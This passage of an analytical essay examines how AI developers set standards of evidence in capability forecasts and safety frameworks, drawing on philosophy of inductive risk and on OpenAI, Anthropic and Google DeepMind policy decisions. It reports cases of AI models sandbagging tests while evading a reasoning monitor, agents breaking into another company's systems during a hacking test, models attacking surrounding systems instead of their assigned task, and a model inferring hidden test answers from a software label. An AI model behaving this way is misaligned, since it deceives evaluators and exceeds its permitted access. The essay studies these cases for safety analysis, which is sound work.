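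The counts don't show anyone's motives, because the classification system had changed between readings and experts can disagree honestly about a slide. Nor does the case show that values must decide the matter, because a regulator who received all three readings could see that the increase at the middle dose was between 16 and 35 points. But a regulator who received only one reading could not have known how much the result depended on the pathologist. A legislature that hears a single figure from an AI developer is in a similar position.

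### Values as a standard and values as evidence

Douglas agrees with Hempel that wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it, so she distinguishes two roles for values in research. In an indirect role, values help a scientist decide whether the evidence is sufficient, given the harm that an error would cause. In a direct role, they are a reason for a choice. Douglas allows a direct role when a scientist chooses a topic or refuses to carry out a cruel experiment, but only an indirect role when the scientist interprets data or judges a hypothesis.

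A company's forecasters who are only 30 percent confident could therefore warn the safety team because a miss would be terrible, but they could not raise their confidence to 60 percent for that reason.

Outsiders can't observe which role a value plays in someone's reasoning. Douglas suggests looking at how people respond to new evidence. If their values have only set a standard of evidence, strong new evidence should eventually meet it and change what they say. Someone who never changes position must either consider one kind of error overwhelmingly worse than the other or be treating a preference as evidence. She thinks others have reason not to rely on that person in either case.

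Dressel shows in *Inductive risk* that limiting values to an indirect role doesn't guarantee that evidence will matter. He derives a probability threshold equivalent to the one for actions. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1 percent. Almost any evidence will exceed that, so the value practically decides the outcome even though it only sets the standard.

Someone can also benefit from an error. Dressel's example is a placebo, which can help patients because they mistakenly believe in it. A company that publishes an exciting forecast might similarly attract investment even if the forecast later fails. The company's cost of a false alarm would then be negative, and it would do better to publish than to stay silent at any probability, so no evidence against the forecast could change its decision. A company could therefore follow the threshold formula faithfully,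 using only its own costs, and give the public no information about the probability. This doesn't show that companies publish forecasts for this reason.

Dressel therefore allows values less influence than Douglas does. He argues that a perfect scientist, whose first priority is to advance science, should normally consult moral values only when two options, such as two models, are equally promising scientifically. He thinks such ties are fairly common when evidence is scarce. He accepts that working scientists may sometimes need to put avoiding a grave harm ahead of scientific merit, but says they should then describe their choice as an ethical decision rather than a scientific finding.

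When a forecasting team's data fit several curves about equally well, the team may plan around a steeper one if failing to predict a capability would be worse than a false alarm. But it should not tell the public that the data support that curve over the others.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç reject even an indirect role for values in scientific inference. They accept that scientists can always be wrong, but deny that this creates a gap that only moral values can fill. They point out that scientists use a significance level to decide whether to accept a piece of data as showing an effect, but need several independent kinds of evidence before they accept a theory. Adding values could also prolong a scientific dispute, because disagreements about social values may be harder to resolve than disagreements about evidence. Capability forecasts are a difficult case for this view because developers often have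 to decide before the further evidence is available.

### One forecast for many audiences

If standards of evidence can depend on how harmful an error would be, a company might defend almost any result by saying it was especially worried about false alarms. Sikorski (2024) argues that philosophers who let moral and political values into the core of research must accept some bias towards funders as legitimate. Torsten Wilholt has tried to avoid this conclusion without returning to value-free science.

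One of Wilholt's cases is bisphenol A, a chemical in many plastics that resembles the hormone oestrogen. He notes that 90 percent of government-funded low-dose experiments found significant harmful effects, while none of the industry-funded ones did. Ohnesorge explains in *The Limits of Conventional Justification* that industry-funded researchers had repeatedly used a strain of rat known to be insensitive to oestrogen. They could have claimed to be guarding against false alarms, since a needless ban would remove a useful material from medical instruments and other products.

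Wilholt replies that researchers need shared standards to trust one another's results. No balance between false alarms and misses is uniquely correct, just as neither side of the road is the correct one to drive on, but everyone benefits from settling on one. Bias, in his view, is breaking the shared standard to make a preferred result more likely. So the researchers who chose the insensitive rats did something wrong even if nobody can prove that their field had struck the ideal balance.

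A subtler case concerned vinyl chloride, another chemical used to make plastics. In a study funded by the Chemical Manufacturers' Association, the epidemiologist Richard Doll excluded brain cancers when calculating deaths because no independent study had confirmed a link to vinyl chloride. Asking for independent confirmation is usually sensible, but according to Ohnesorge, toxicologists came to regard both this study and the bisphenol A experiments as scientific failures.

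Wilholt's approach gives limited help with AI forecasts because the field has few settled conventions. A developer could show investors an upward-bending curve and lawmakers a straight line, and both would have some support in Epoch's comparison. For Wilholt's test to be useful, forecasters would have to agree on methods before knowing what results those methods would produce.

The agreed method might also be a bad one. Ohnesorge objects that an industry can benefit from a flawed convention without breaking it, and argues that researchers should treat conventions as provisional and test them against experience. Regulators don't always share a convention either. The European Environment Agency describes how American and European authorities reached different assessments of bisphenol A from similar evidence. Capability forecasts at least allow the testing Ohnesorge wants, since people can record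 which methods most accurately predicted what later models could do.

The philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists should hold their public claims to a fixed, high standard of evidence, so that people can rely on those claims whatever their own values are. A scientist advising one client can ask which mistake the client fears most, but this doesn't work for a public audience, whose members fear different mistakes.

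Under this rule, the company could not tell investors that automated research was coming and then tell lawmakers that the evidence was too weak. If the chance is 30 percent, neither "it will happen" nor "it won't" would meet a high standard. The company might therefore say nothing, and people might mistake its silence for reassurance. It could avoid this by announcing that its forecasters put the chance at 30 percent. That statement can meet a very high standard, because the company knows what its forecasters think.

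Gregor Betz, who defends value-free science, recommends hedging of this kind more generally. Scientists can give a probability, call an outcome possible, or say that a result holds if certain assumptions are true. He argues that with enough qualifications, their claims can become certain beyond reasonable doubt, leaving no important risk of error that would require value judgments. His motive is partly democratic, because he thinks scientists who build their own moral views into their findings take decisions away from the public.

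The company's forecasters might follow Betz and write that AI could do most AI research within two years if the present trend continues and if systems that can finish long tasks can also run a research programme. That would show lawmakers which assumptions to question. But a forecast with enough conditions is useless, and Hicks and colleagues argue that deciding how much to hedge involves the same choice between avoiding error and providing information.

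Hedged advice can be practical. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz considers seismologists who think there is a 5 percent chance of a major earthquake. They can say that leaving is worthwhile for anyone who thinks being at home in an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad as a needless evacuation. They don't have to declare people safe or tell them to leave. The company could likewise tell the committee that, at 30 percent, a testing rule is worthwhile if it would prevent more than about 3.3 times as much harm as it costs. The lawmakers would then have to judge the harm and the cost themselves.

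Katie Steele doubts that advisers can always report their uncertainty without distorting it. Her example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments and asks its authors to express their confidence in standard categories. An adviser with a more finely graded opinion has to fit it into one category, which may make it sound stronger or weaker than it is. Steele argues that choosing the category requires a judgement about which distortion would be worse. Ohnesorge cites her work as a challenge to Betz, who had used the panel's guidance as an example of value-free reporting.

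On the panel's scale, "unlikely" means a probability of at most 33 percent, and "about as likely as not" means 33 to 66 percent. The company's 30 percent would therefore count as unlikely, while 35 percent would count as about as likely as not. If the forecasters think the probability is between 10 and 50 percent, they could defend either phrase. A company could use the more worrying phrase with one audience and the more reassuring one with another without changing its forecast. Publishing the number beside the phrase prevents most of this, though the forecasters still have to choose the number.

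### When different standards are legitimate

Most of these philosophers had in mind scientists who advise somebody else. An AI developer makes the forecast, may profit from it, and advises lawmakers on how to respond. Jeffrey's division of labour between those who estimate and those who decide does not hold when one company does both. The arguments above still suggest four conditions under which a developer can legitimately apply different standards to the same forecast.

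A company must use one probability throughout, unless the evidence changes. Jeffrey, Levi and Betz would insist on this, but Kevin Elliott might not. Douglas describes his view as allowing values to be reasons for accepting a model if they serve the openly stated goals of an assessment, for instance when people need a quick answer more than an accurate one. A company might then have a rough forecast for one purpose and a careful one for another, which seems acceptable if it shows both forecasts to both audiences. Hicks and colleagues would add that a single number can still depend on value judgements, so using it everywhere makes a company consistent but not neutral.

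The company must also state the harms it weighed in setting its standards. It could demand 60 percent confidence because a false alarm would do serious harm or because a delay would do little, and until it says which, nobody can check whether those harms explain the difference between its standards. Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgements in this way. Wilholt would probably object to doing this case by case, since conventions save researchers from arguing about the harms of error in every study. Dressel considers disclosure alone insufficient, because a reader who disagrees with a choice can seldom work out what a different model would have shown. The company should therefore publish results under several assumptions.

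When its advice or decisions affect other people, the company must consider the consequences for them as well as for itself. Otherwise it may demand far more evidence for a safety measure than society should. Betz would not want forecasters to weigh the consequences for the public at all, because he thinks that choice belongs to the public. Hicks and colleagues answer that experts can replace their own values with ones that elected representatives or the affected groups have endorsed. The philosopher Janet Kourany thinks neither endorsement is enough, because research should follow sound social values and a majority may not hold them.

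Finally, the company must set thresholds the same way even when it dislikes the result. Suppose it asks the legislature for a subsidy that would waste 10 units of public money if automated research never came and bring a net benefit of 15 if it did. The subsidy is justified only if the probability of automated research is above 40 percent. The threshold for the testing rule was 25 percent, so a 30 percent forecast justifies the rule but not the subsidy. A company that supports the subsidy and opposes the rule is wrong about both, unless it can show that these cost estimates are mistaken.

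The condition applies to the company's critics too. A campaigner who thinks a 30 percent chance of dangerous automation is enough to act on cannot dismiss a 30 percent chance of major medical advances as speculation. The campaigner can argue that the automation would do more harm than the advances would do good, which is a claim about consequences.

Few philosophers would openly reject this last condition, but Dressel's work shows that meeting it is not enough. People who treat every miss as infinitely bad can apply their rule consistently and never learn anything from the evidence. Requiring people to state how bad they think each kind of error would be offers some protection, because others can then see that assumption and reject it.

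The company's witness could meet all four conditions and still ask the legislature to wait, arguing that a year's delay would do little harm. But if a lawmaker then proposed a testing rule that expired after a year, the company would have to support it, given the costs in the earlier example.

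## Who must prove what in company safety frameworks

The hypothetical company's witness asked the legislature to wait for stronger evidence that automated research was coming. Developers also have to decide whether to wait for stronger evidence about their own models. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs new safeguards. Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, and the company then applies a default. Ruling in means adding safeguards only once someone has shown that the model has the dangerous capability, while ruling out means adding them unless someone has shown that the model lacks it.

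Suppose two companies both count a claim as shown at 90 percent confidence, and both see a 40 percent chance that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The first is ruling in, which means it adds safeguards only if the capability is shown to be present, so it releases the model without new ones. The second is ruling out, which means it adds safeguards unless the capability is shown to be absent. It adds them because it is only 60 percent confident that the model lacks the capability.

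Ruling in puts the action threshold at 90 percent here, and ruling out puts it at 10 percent. The threshold formula can also be used in reverse to find the implied cost ratio, which is the ratio of false-alarm cost to miss cost that would make a given threshold $t$ reasonable. This ratio is $t/(1-t)$. Ruling in is therefore reasonable if needless safeguards are nine times as bad as missing ones, and ruling out is reasonable if the reverse is true. Changing "if" to "unless" in a policy shifts the implied ratio by a factor of 81, even when the policy doesn't mention a probability or a cost.

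### How little a clean test can prove

Ruling out is difficult when the danger is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how difficult. A red-team evaluation is a test in which people or programs try to make a model do harm. Its result matters to the extent that a dangerous model and an acceptable one would produce it with different probabilities, which the likelihood ratio measures:

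$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{elevated risk})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{acceptable risk})}$$

The new odds of elevated risk are the earlier odds multiplied by $\Lambda$. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which a single result could change the odds under a fixed testing budget. For a fixed list of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a test that produces no harmful answers.

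AdvBench, a widely cited test, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model with elevated risk would answer one prompt in 1,000 harmfully, and an acceptable model one in 2,000. The first would produce a clean sheet 59 percent of the time and the second 77 percent, so

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77$$

A tester who began with a 50 percent suspicion of elevated risk would still have a 44 percent suspicion after a perfect score, the most reassuring result possible on these prompts. A company that required 90 percent confidence of safety could never get it from this test, while a company that was ruling in risk would release the model after the same score.

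The same test is much better at detecting common failures. If one model gave harmful answers once in 100 prompts and the other once in 200, a test with no harmful answers would cut the suspicion from 50 percent to about 7. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. They can support claims about frequent harms, but they are far too small to support claims about rare, catastrophic ones.

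How large a test has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay should approve release only if the probability that the model is unsafe is below about 1 percent. Starting from even odds, the regulator needs 915 clean answers to get below that threshold if the elevated rate is one in 100, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions. Test writers also tend to produce many variants of a few templates, which reduces the information a test provides. If the prompts come in families of 25 and answers within a family are slightly correlated (0.1), 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

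Kaur had to assume the harm rates because companies publish few. Harm rates also differ from capability thresholds, which usually concern whether a model can do something at all. One reproducible success comes close to proving that it can, but if every test fails, it may only be because the testers didn't prompt the model in the right way.

Skilled testers can narrow the gap. For example, a team's methods might find a capability 90 percent of the time when a model has it, and wrongly seem to find it 10 percent of the time when the model doesn't. If the team starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a model has the capability, one failed attempt to find it lowers that chance to 10 percent. But the team can know its success rate only by trying its methods on a model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report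 the resulting rate.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed to, but not whether it would do so on its own. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably, so a low score on a dangerous-capability test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

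### How sure the frameworks require companies to be

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It reaches Critical if it could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

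OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and a score above one suggests that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. This is close to ruling in, where safeguards are required only if the evidence shows that the model has the capability. Yet OpenAI also treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. These passages could be used to argue either for or against starting that work when the chance of crossing is 40 percent.

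The burden of proof is clearer once OpenAI has classified a model as High. The advisory group recommends release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so somebody has to show that they work. But the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July puts the burden on the developer more explicitly. It calls for a "strong argument" that a model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, so missing evidence counts against the developer. However, this standard is one of the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following them on its own.

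Anthropic's plans for itself are more modest than the industry recommendation. For models that could help create new kinds of biological weapon, the recommendation would probably require security strong enough to defeat well-funded attackers. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to meet the "strong argument" standard and to delay development if necessary.

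Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework defines its hacking threshold by the harm that would follow. A model reaches the threshold when it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). A small chance of an enormous attack could in principle be enough. The threshold includes no figure for the chance or the harm, so the company decides what counts as severe.

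None of these passages states a probability, and the companies don't cover the same dangers. Anthropic postponed setting a hacking threshold in 2025 and dropped the category in February 2026, although it still tests for the ability. If a model's hacking ability required OpenAI to stop development until the company had specified suitable safeguards, the same model would therefore cross no hacking threshold at Anthropic.

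### Biology decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic have both added biological safeguards without proof that a model needed them. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule that out. The protections include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and measures against theft of the model.

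Three months later OpenAI rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI called the decision precautionary and acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

Both companies added safeguards because they couldn't rule out a dangerous capability. That is easy to defend, since a needless filter frustrates some legitimate biologists and uses some computing power, whereas a missing one might help a terrorist. But their statements don't show how cautious they were, because a company that acts at a 5 percent chance of danger and one that waits for 40 percent could both truthfully write that they lacked definitive evidence.

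OpenAI also treated Astra, which it released in September 2026, as High in biology. It ran four tests of laboratory knowledge a novice would lack and compared Astra's scores with thresholds based on human experts' performance.

| Test | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
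| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

When Astra refused a question, OpenAI assumed that it could have answered correctly. That assumption pushed the tacit-knowledge score above its threshold and raised the number of tests passed from two to three. A scoring rule can therefore act as a default, as this one did by treating missing evidence as evidence of capability.

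OpenAI handled the Critical threshold differently. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four Critical tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. In one test, Astra had to predict how mutations would change a human protein's activity. It scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. The reasoning is that someone designing a new pathogen would need skills like this, so a model without them could not complete the whole design process.

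That argument is sensible if the tests measure skills the job requires and the thresholds are set correctly. OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary and difficult to set. For the three new tests, it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Some outside evidence was less comforting. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra before release, found that Astra was the first model in its tests to generate designable proteins within the limits on time and computing power.

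Doubt therefore led to safeguards at the High threshold, while at the Critical threshold low scores on proxy tests were enough to avoid further measures. The difference might be justified, because a false alarm would be more disruptive at the Critical threshold. OpenAI already had High safeguards and could apply them to another model fairly easily, whereas a Critical rating would have required it to halt development until it had specified stronger ones. But missing a Critical capability would also be much worse, since OpenAI associates Critical biological capability with millions of possible deaths. When false alarms and misses both become more harmful, the evidence needed to justify acting can rise or fall. Outsiders would need OpenAI's estimates of both harms to tell whether it had changed its standard of evidence in the right direction.

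Anthropic made a similar pair of judgements about biological weapons in 2026. Its lower threshold covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of weapon. The higher one covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic has also found it harder to rule out that models have crossed thresholds in other areas, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledges this for automated AI research.

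### The restriction of Astra

OpenAI went further for hacking than for biology. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that after a few days of new test results it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

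OpenAI moved Astra into more isolated environments, monitored all its tool use, and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements, but it did not stop all work on the model. Its framework calls for halting development of Critical models until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it had now specified them, or that nobody had yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. The framework also requires extra safeguards during the development of any model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, and the August restrictions fit that rule.

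OpenAI published the confirmation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws had appeared in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it escaped from a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

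OpenAI could confirm that Astra had this capability because its testers could safely watch it break into their own machines. Biological capabilities can rarely be demonstrated this way. Equally direct proof that a model could help create a pandemic would require an experiment that nobody should run. This is a strong reason to use different defaults for cyber and biological dangers, even if the two were equally harmful.

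The August decision was correct in hindsight, but one correct alarm is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's standard was set at the right level. A company that restricted every model would also have restricted this one. To judge the standard, outsiders would also need to know how often it produced false alarms and what the consequences of each were.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the computing power the company used for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and error. In the week after 7 August, the amount allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that total computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2 percent.

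Earlier, in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and most of Astra's computing from 20 July to 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. The August fall therefore started from an unusual level.

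Computing totals also leave out much of the burden. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to research, and that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covered. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Some of these burdens came from the Hugging Face incident and would have arisen without the alarm over Astra. The other models may also have been less useful to researchers than Astra would have been.

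Even so, the restriction seems to have been much less disruptive than a general halt would have been. OpenAI presents the shift to other models as a sign that computing power is flexible. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* accepts this but points out that the figures also measure how much a safety restriction achieved inside a company that wanted it to succeed. Both readings affect the action threshold. If restricting one model causes little disruption, a company should do it on fairly weak evidence. But if the danger lies in the company's research as a whole, the restriction also prevents little harm, because the research continues on other models. The alarm over Astra concerned what Astra itself could do, so the restriction at least applied to the right model.

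OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after concluding that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests with prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitors provide further protection. The framework doesn't specify a sufficient refusal rate, so these results don't show whether OpenAI met its own standard.

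In another test, models could attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of cases, and Astra never tried. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to Astra's system card saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Kaur's calculation supports the same conclusion.

### When companies change the rules

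A company can also change its standard of evidence by revising the framework. OpenAI's 2025 revision included a clause on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the rival's release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

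Fortune (2025) reported that the revision would let OpenAI release a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already done so. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Experts were divided, and several praised OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily. The clause is narrower than Fortune's summary suggests, because it lets OpenAI weaken safeguards but not remove them.

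The argument for such a clause is reasonable. If criminals can already use a rival's model, restricting OpenAI's prevents less harm, which raises the threshold for acting. But if every developer reasons this way and treats the others' carelessness as fixed, they can end up in a race to weaken safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows such a race but can't stop it, since the rival may cut its safeguards again.

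The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tracks under the framework. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed a society-wide response. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument "entirely unpersuasive", since a problem that needs a society-wide response may still need one from the developer.

Changes to tests are harder to judge, because companies can have good reasons to replace them. Once every new model scores near the maximum on a test, it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a merely competent one. OpenAI gave this reason for retiring two hacking tests that it had used for the High threshold. But a critic might suspect a company of dropping any test on which its models were about to score high enough to require safeguards.

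That suspicion doesn't fit the two biology tests that OpenAI retired from its Critical assessment of Astra. Astra scored 0 percent on one, against a threshold of 30, and about 11 percent on the other, against a threshold of 90. Neither score was close to requiring a halt. OpenAI had also found a flaw in the first test. The test was supposed to hide how many of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, but some early versions of the model inferred the number from a label in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI published the final scores and its reasons for retiring the tests, which allows outsiders to check the suspicion.

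OpenAI is considering retiring its tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols because they may be saturated. Astra exceeded the thresholds on both. It also exceeded the threshold on one of the two tests that would remain, but fell short on the other, so any replacements could determine whether a later model counts as High. Kaur recommends that companies register their tests and decision rules before they see the results, which would make it much easier to tell whether a company changed a test to improve it or to get a result it wanted.

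OpenAI has sometimes revised its rules later than it intended. In April 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it would update the framework, but two weeks later it rated Astra Critical under the old definitions.

Anthropic has revised its policy more often. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor, but it made the requirement easier to meet.

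Anthropic had earlier changed its policy on forecasting. Its first policy required a sixfold safety margin, so that its tests would give warning before a larger model became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, because its methods could not make such predictions confidently. It had used observation and rough predictions instead, and it judged the risk minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly. It then updated the policy to reflect this.

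The largest change came in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's main reason is that a careful developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research and leave the least careful developers to set the pace.

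Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the new version abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, says that making such specific commitments was a mistake and that ambitious public goals work better.

Anthropic relaxed a safety commitment based on a forecast. It acknowledges that no developer has yet had to pause while reckless rivals moved ahead, but considers the situation "likely enough" to prepare for. Anthropic also acted on uncertain evidence when it activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so relaxing the commitment is not in itself a double standard. It would become one if the company demanded proof before tightening its rules but kept loosening them based on forecasts.

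The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to acknowledge when those risks are high in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If rivals' behaviour plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. These rules make it harder to relax a standard quietly, but they don't specify how much risk is too much.

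In May 2026 Anthropic also rewrote its higher biological threshold, "to better track the threat model of concern". A better account of how an attack might happen is a good reason to change a threshold. Assessing the same models under both wordings would be the most useful check, because outsiders could then see whether the change made the threshold easier or harder to cross.

### Common thresholds based on expected harm

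Anterola and colleagues propose that developers share a minimum threshold, which outside auditors could check and any company could exceed. For hacking and biological weapons they would base it on expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year $N$, the chance that an attempt succeeds $P$, and the harm done by each success $h$. The harm added by AI is

$$\Delta E[H] = \sum_{\text{attack types}} \left( N_{\text{AI}} P_{\text{AI}} h_{\text{AI}} - N_0 P_0 h_0 \right)$$

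where the subscript 0 marks the values without AI.

Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks of one type each year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs \$1 million. The expected harm is \$200 million a year. If a new model raised the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm would rise by \$250 million, to \$450 million. The method then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. If offering it only to vetted users cut the added harm to a fifth, the model would add \$50 million.

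This approach would make some arguments about whether a capability has been ruled in or ruled out unnecessary. If testers saw a 10 percent chance that a model would add \$10 billion of harm, they would record an expected harm of \$1 billion, without declaring the capability present or absent. Weak evidence would count in proportion to its strength. A company would also have to state a probability, which present frameworks leave out.

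The figures are very uncertain, however. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime does about \$500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90 percent range from \$100 billion to \$1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to \$16.6 billion. If AI increased the harm by 1 percent, it would add \$5 billion to the first figure or \$166 million to the second. California and New York use \$1 billion of damage as one mark of a catastrophic risk, so the choice of baseline could decide whether a model crossed such a threshold. Anterola and colleagues caution that the laws' definitions and their annual estimate don't measure quite the same thing, and that reported losses are only a lower bound. They describe their other inputs, such as the effect of restricting access, as illustrative.

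An extra \$250 million of harm might easily justify a filter but not a halt in development, so the proposal would work best with several thresholds, each tied to a particular safeguard.

Companies' existing rules are similar enough in some areas to make a common standard realistic. OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking describe roughly the same harm, although OpenAI's Critical threshold has no counterpart at either of the other two companies. For automated AI research, the paper proposes measuring the pace of AI progress instead of expected harm. It finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. Until the evidence improves, companies and regulators will still have to choose between a ruling-in and a ruling-out standard for biology.

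## Automated AI research as OpenAI's goal and as its safety threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats automated AI research as a danger, under the name AI self-improvement, alongside hacking and biological weapons. Tracking this danger is awkward for OpenAI because the company is also trying to develop the capability and has a public timetable for doing so.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a system card that gave the model's score on a test of debugging real research experiments as 78.05 percent. OpenAI described this as "below our indicative threshold for High capability". On 6 September, it announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by that month. It added that it was making "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

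A critic could ask why OpenAI announced progress as a milestone but judged that it did not reach a safety threshold. The answer depends on whether the milestone and the threshold describe the same capability.

### The two definitions

OpenAI defines the intern as an AI system able to handle "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including work that a skilled person would need several days to finish. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline".

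| | Automated research intern | High self-improvement capability |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Well-defined research tasks | Whatever a strong mid-career research engineer does |
| Length of task | Up to a few days | Not specified |
| Human direction | Stated | Implied by the word "assistant" |
| Baseline year | None | 2024 |
| What counts as success | A system can do the tasks | Every researcher benefits as much as from such an assistant |

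A system could meet the definition of either an intern or High without meeting the other, although the job titles suggest that High is harder, since a good mid-career engineer is more useful than an intern. Suppose an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks using software tools) can finish a three-day task, but a researcher must spend two days specifying the task and checking the result. The agent qualifies as an intern but saves its supervisor only one day in three. Another agent might reach High without qualifying as an intern if it failed at anything longer than two hours but completed so many short tasks for everyone that it helped more than an experienced engineer would.

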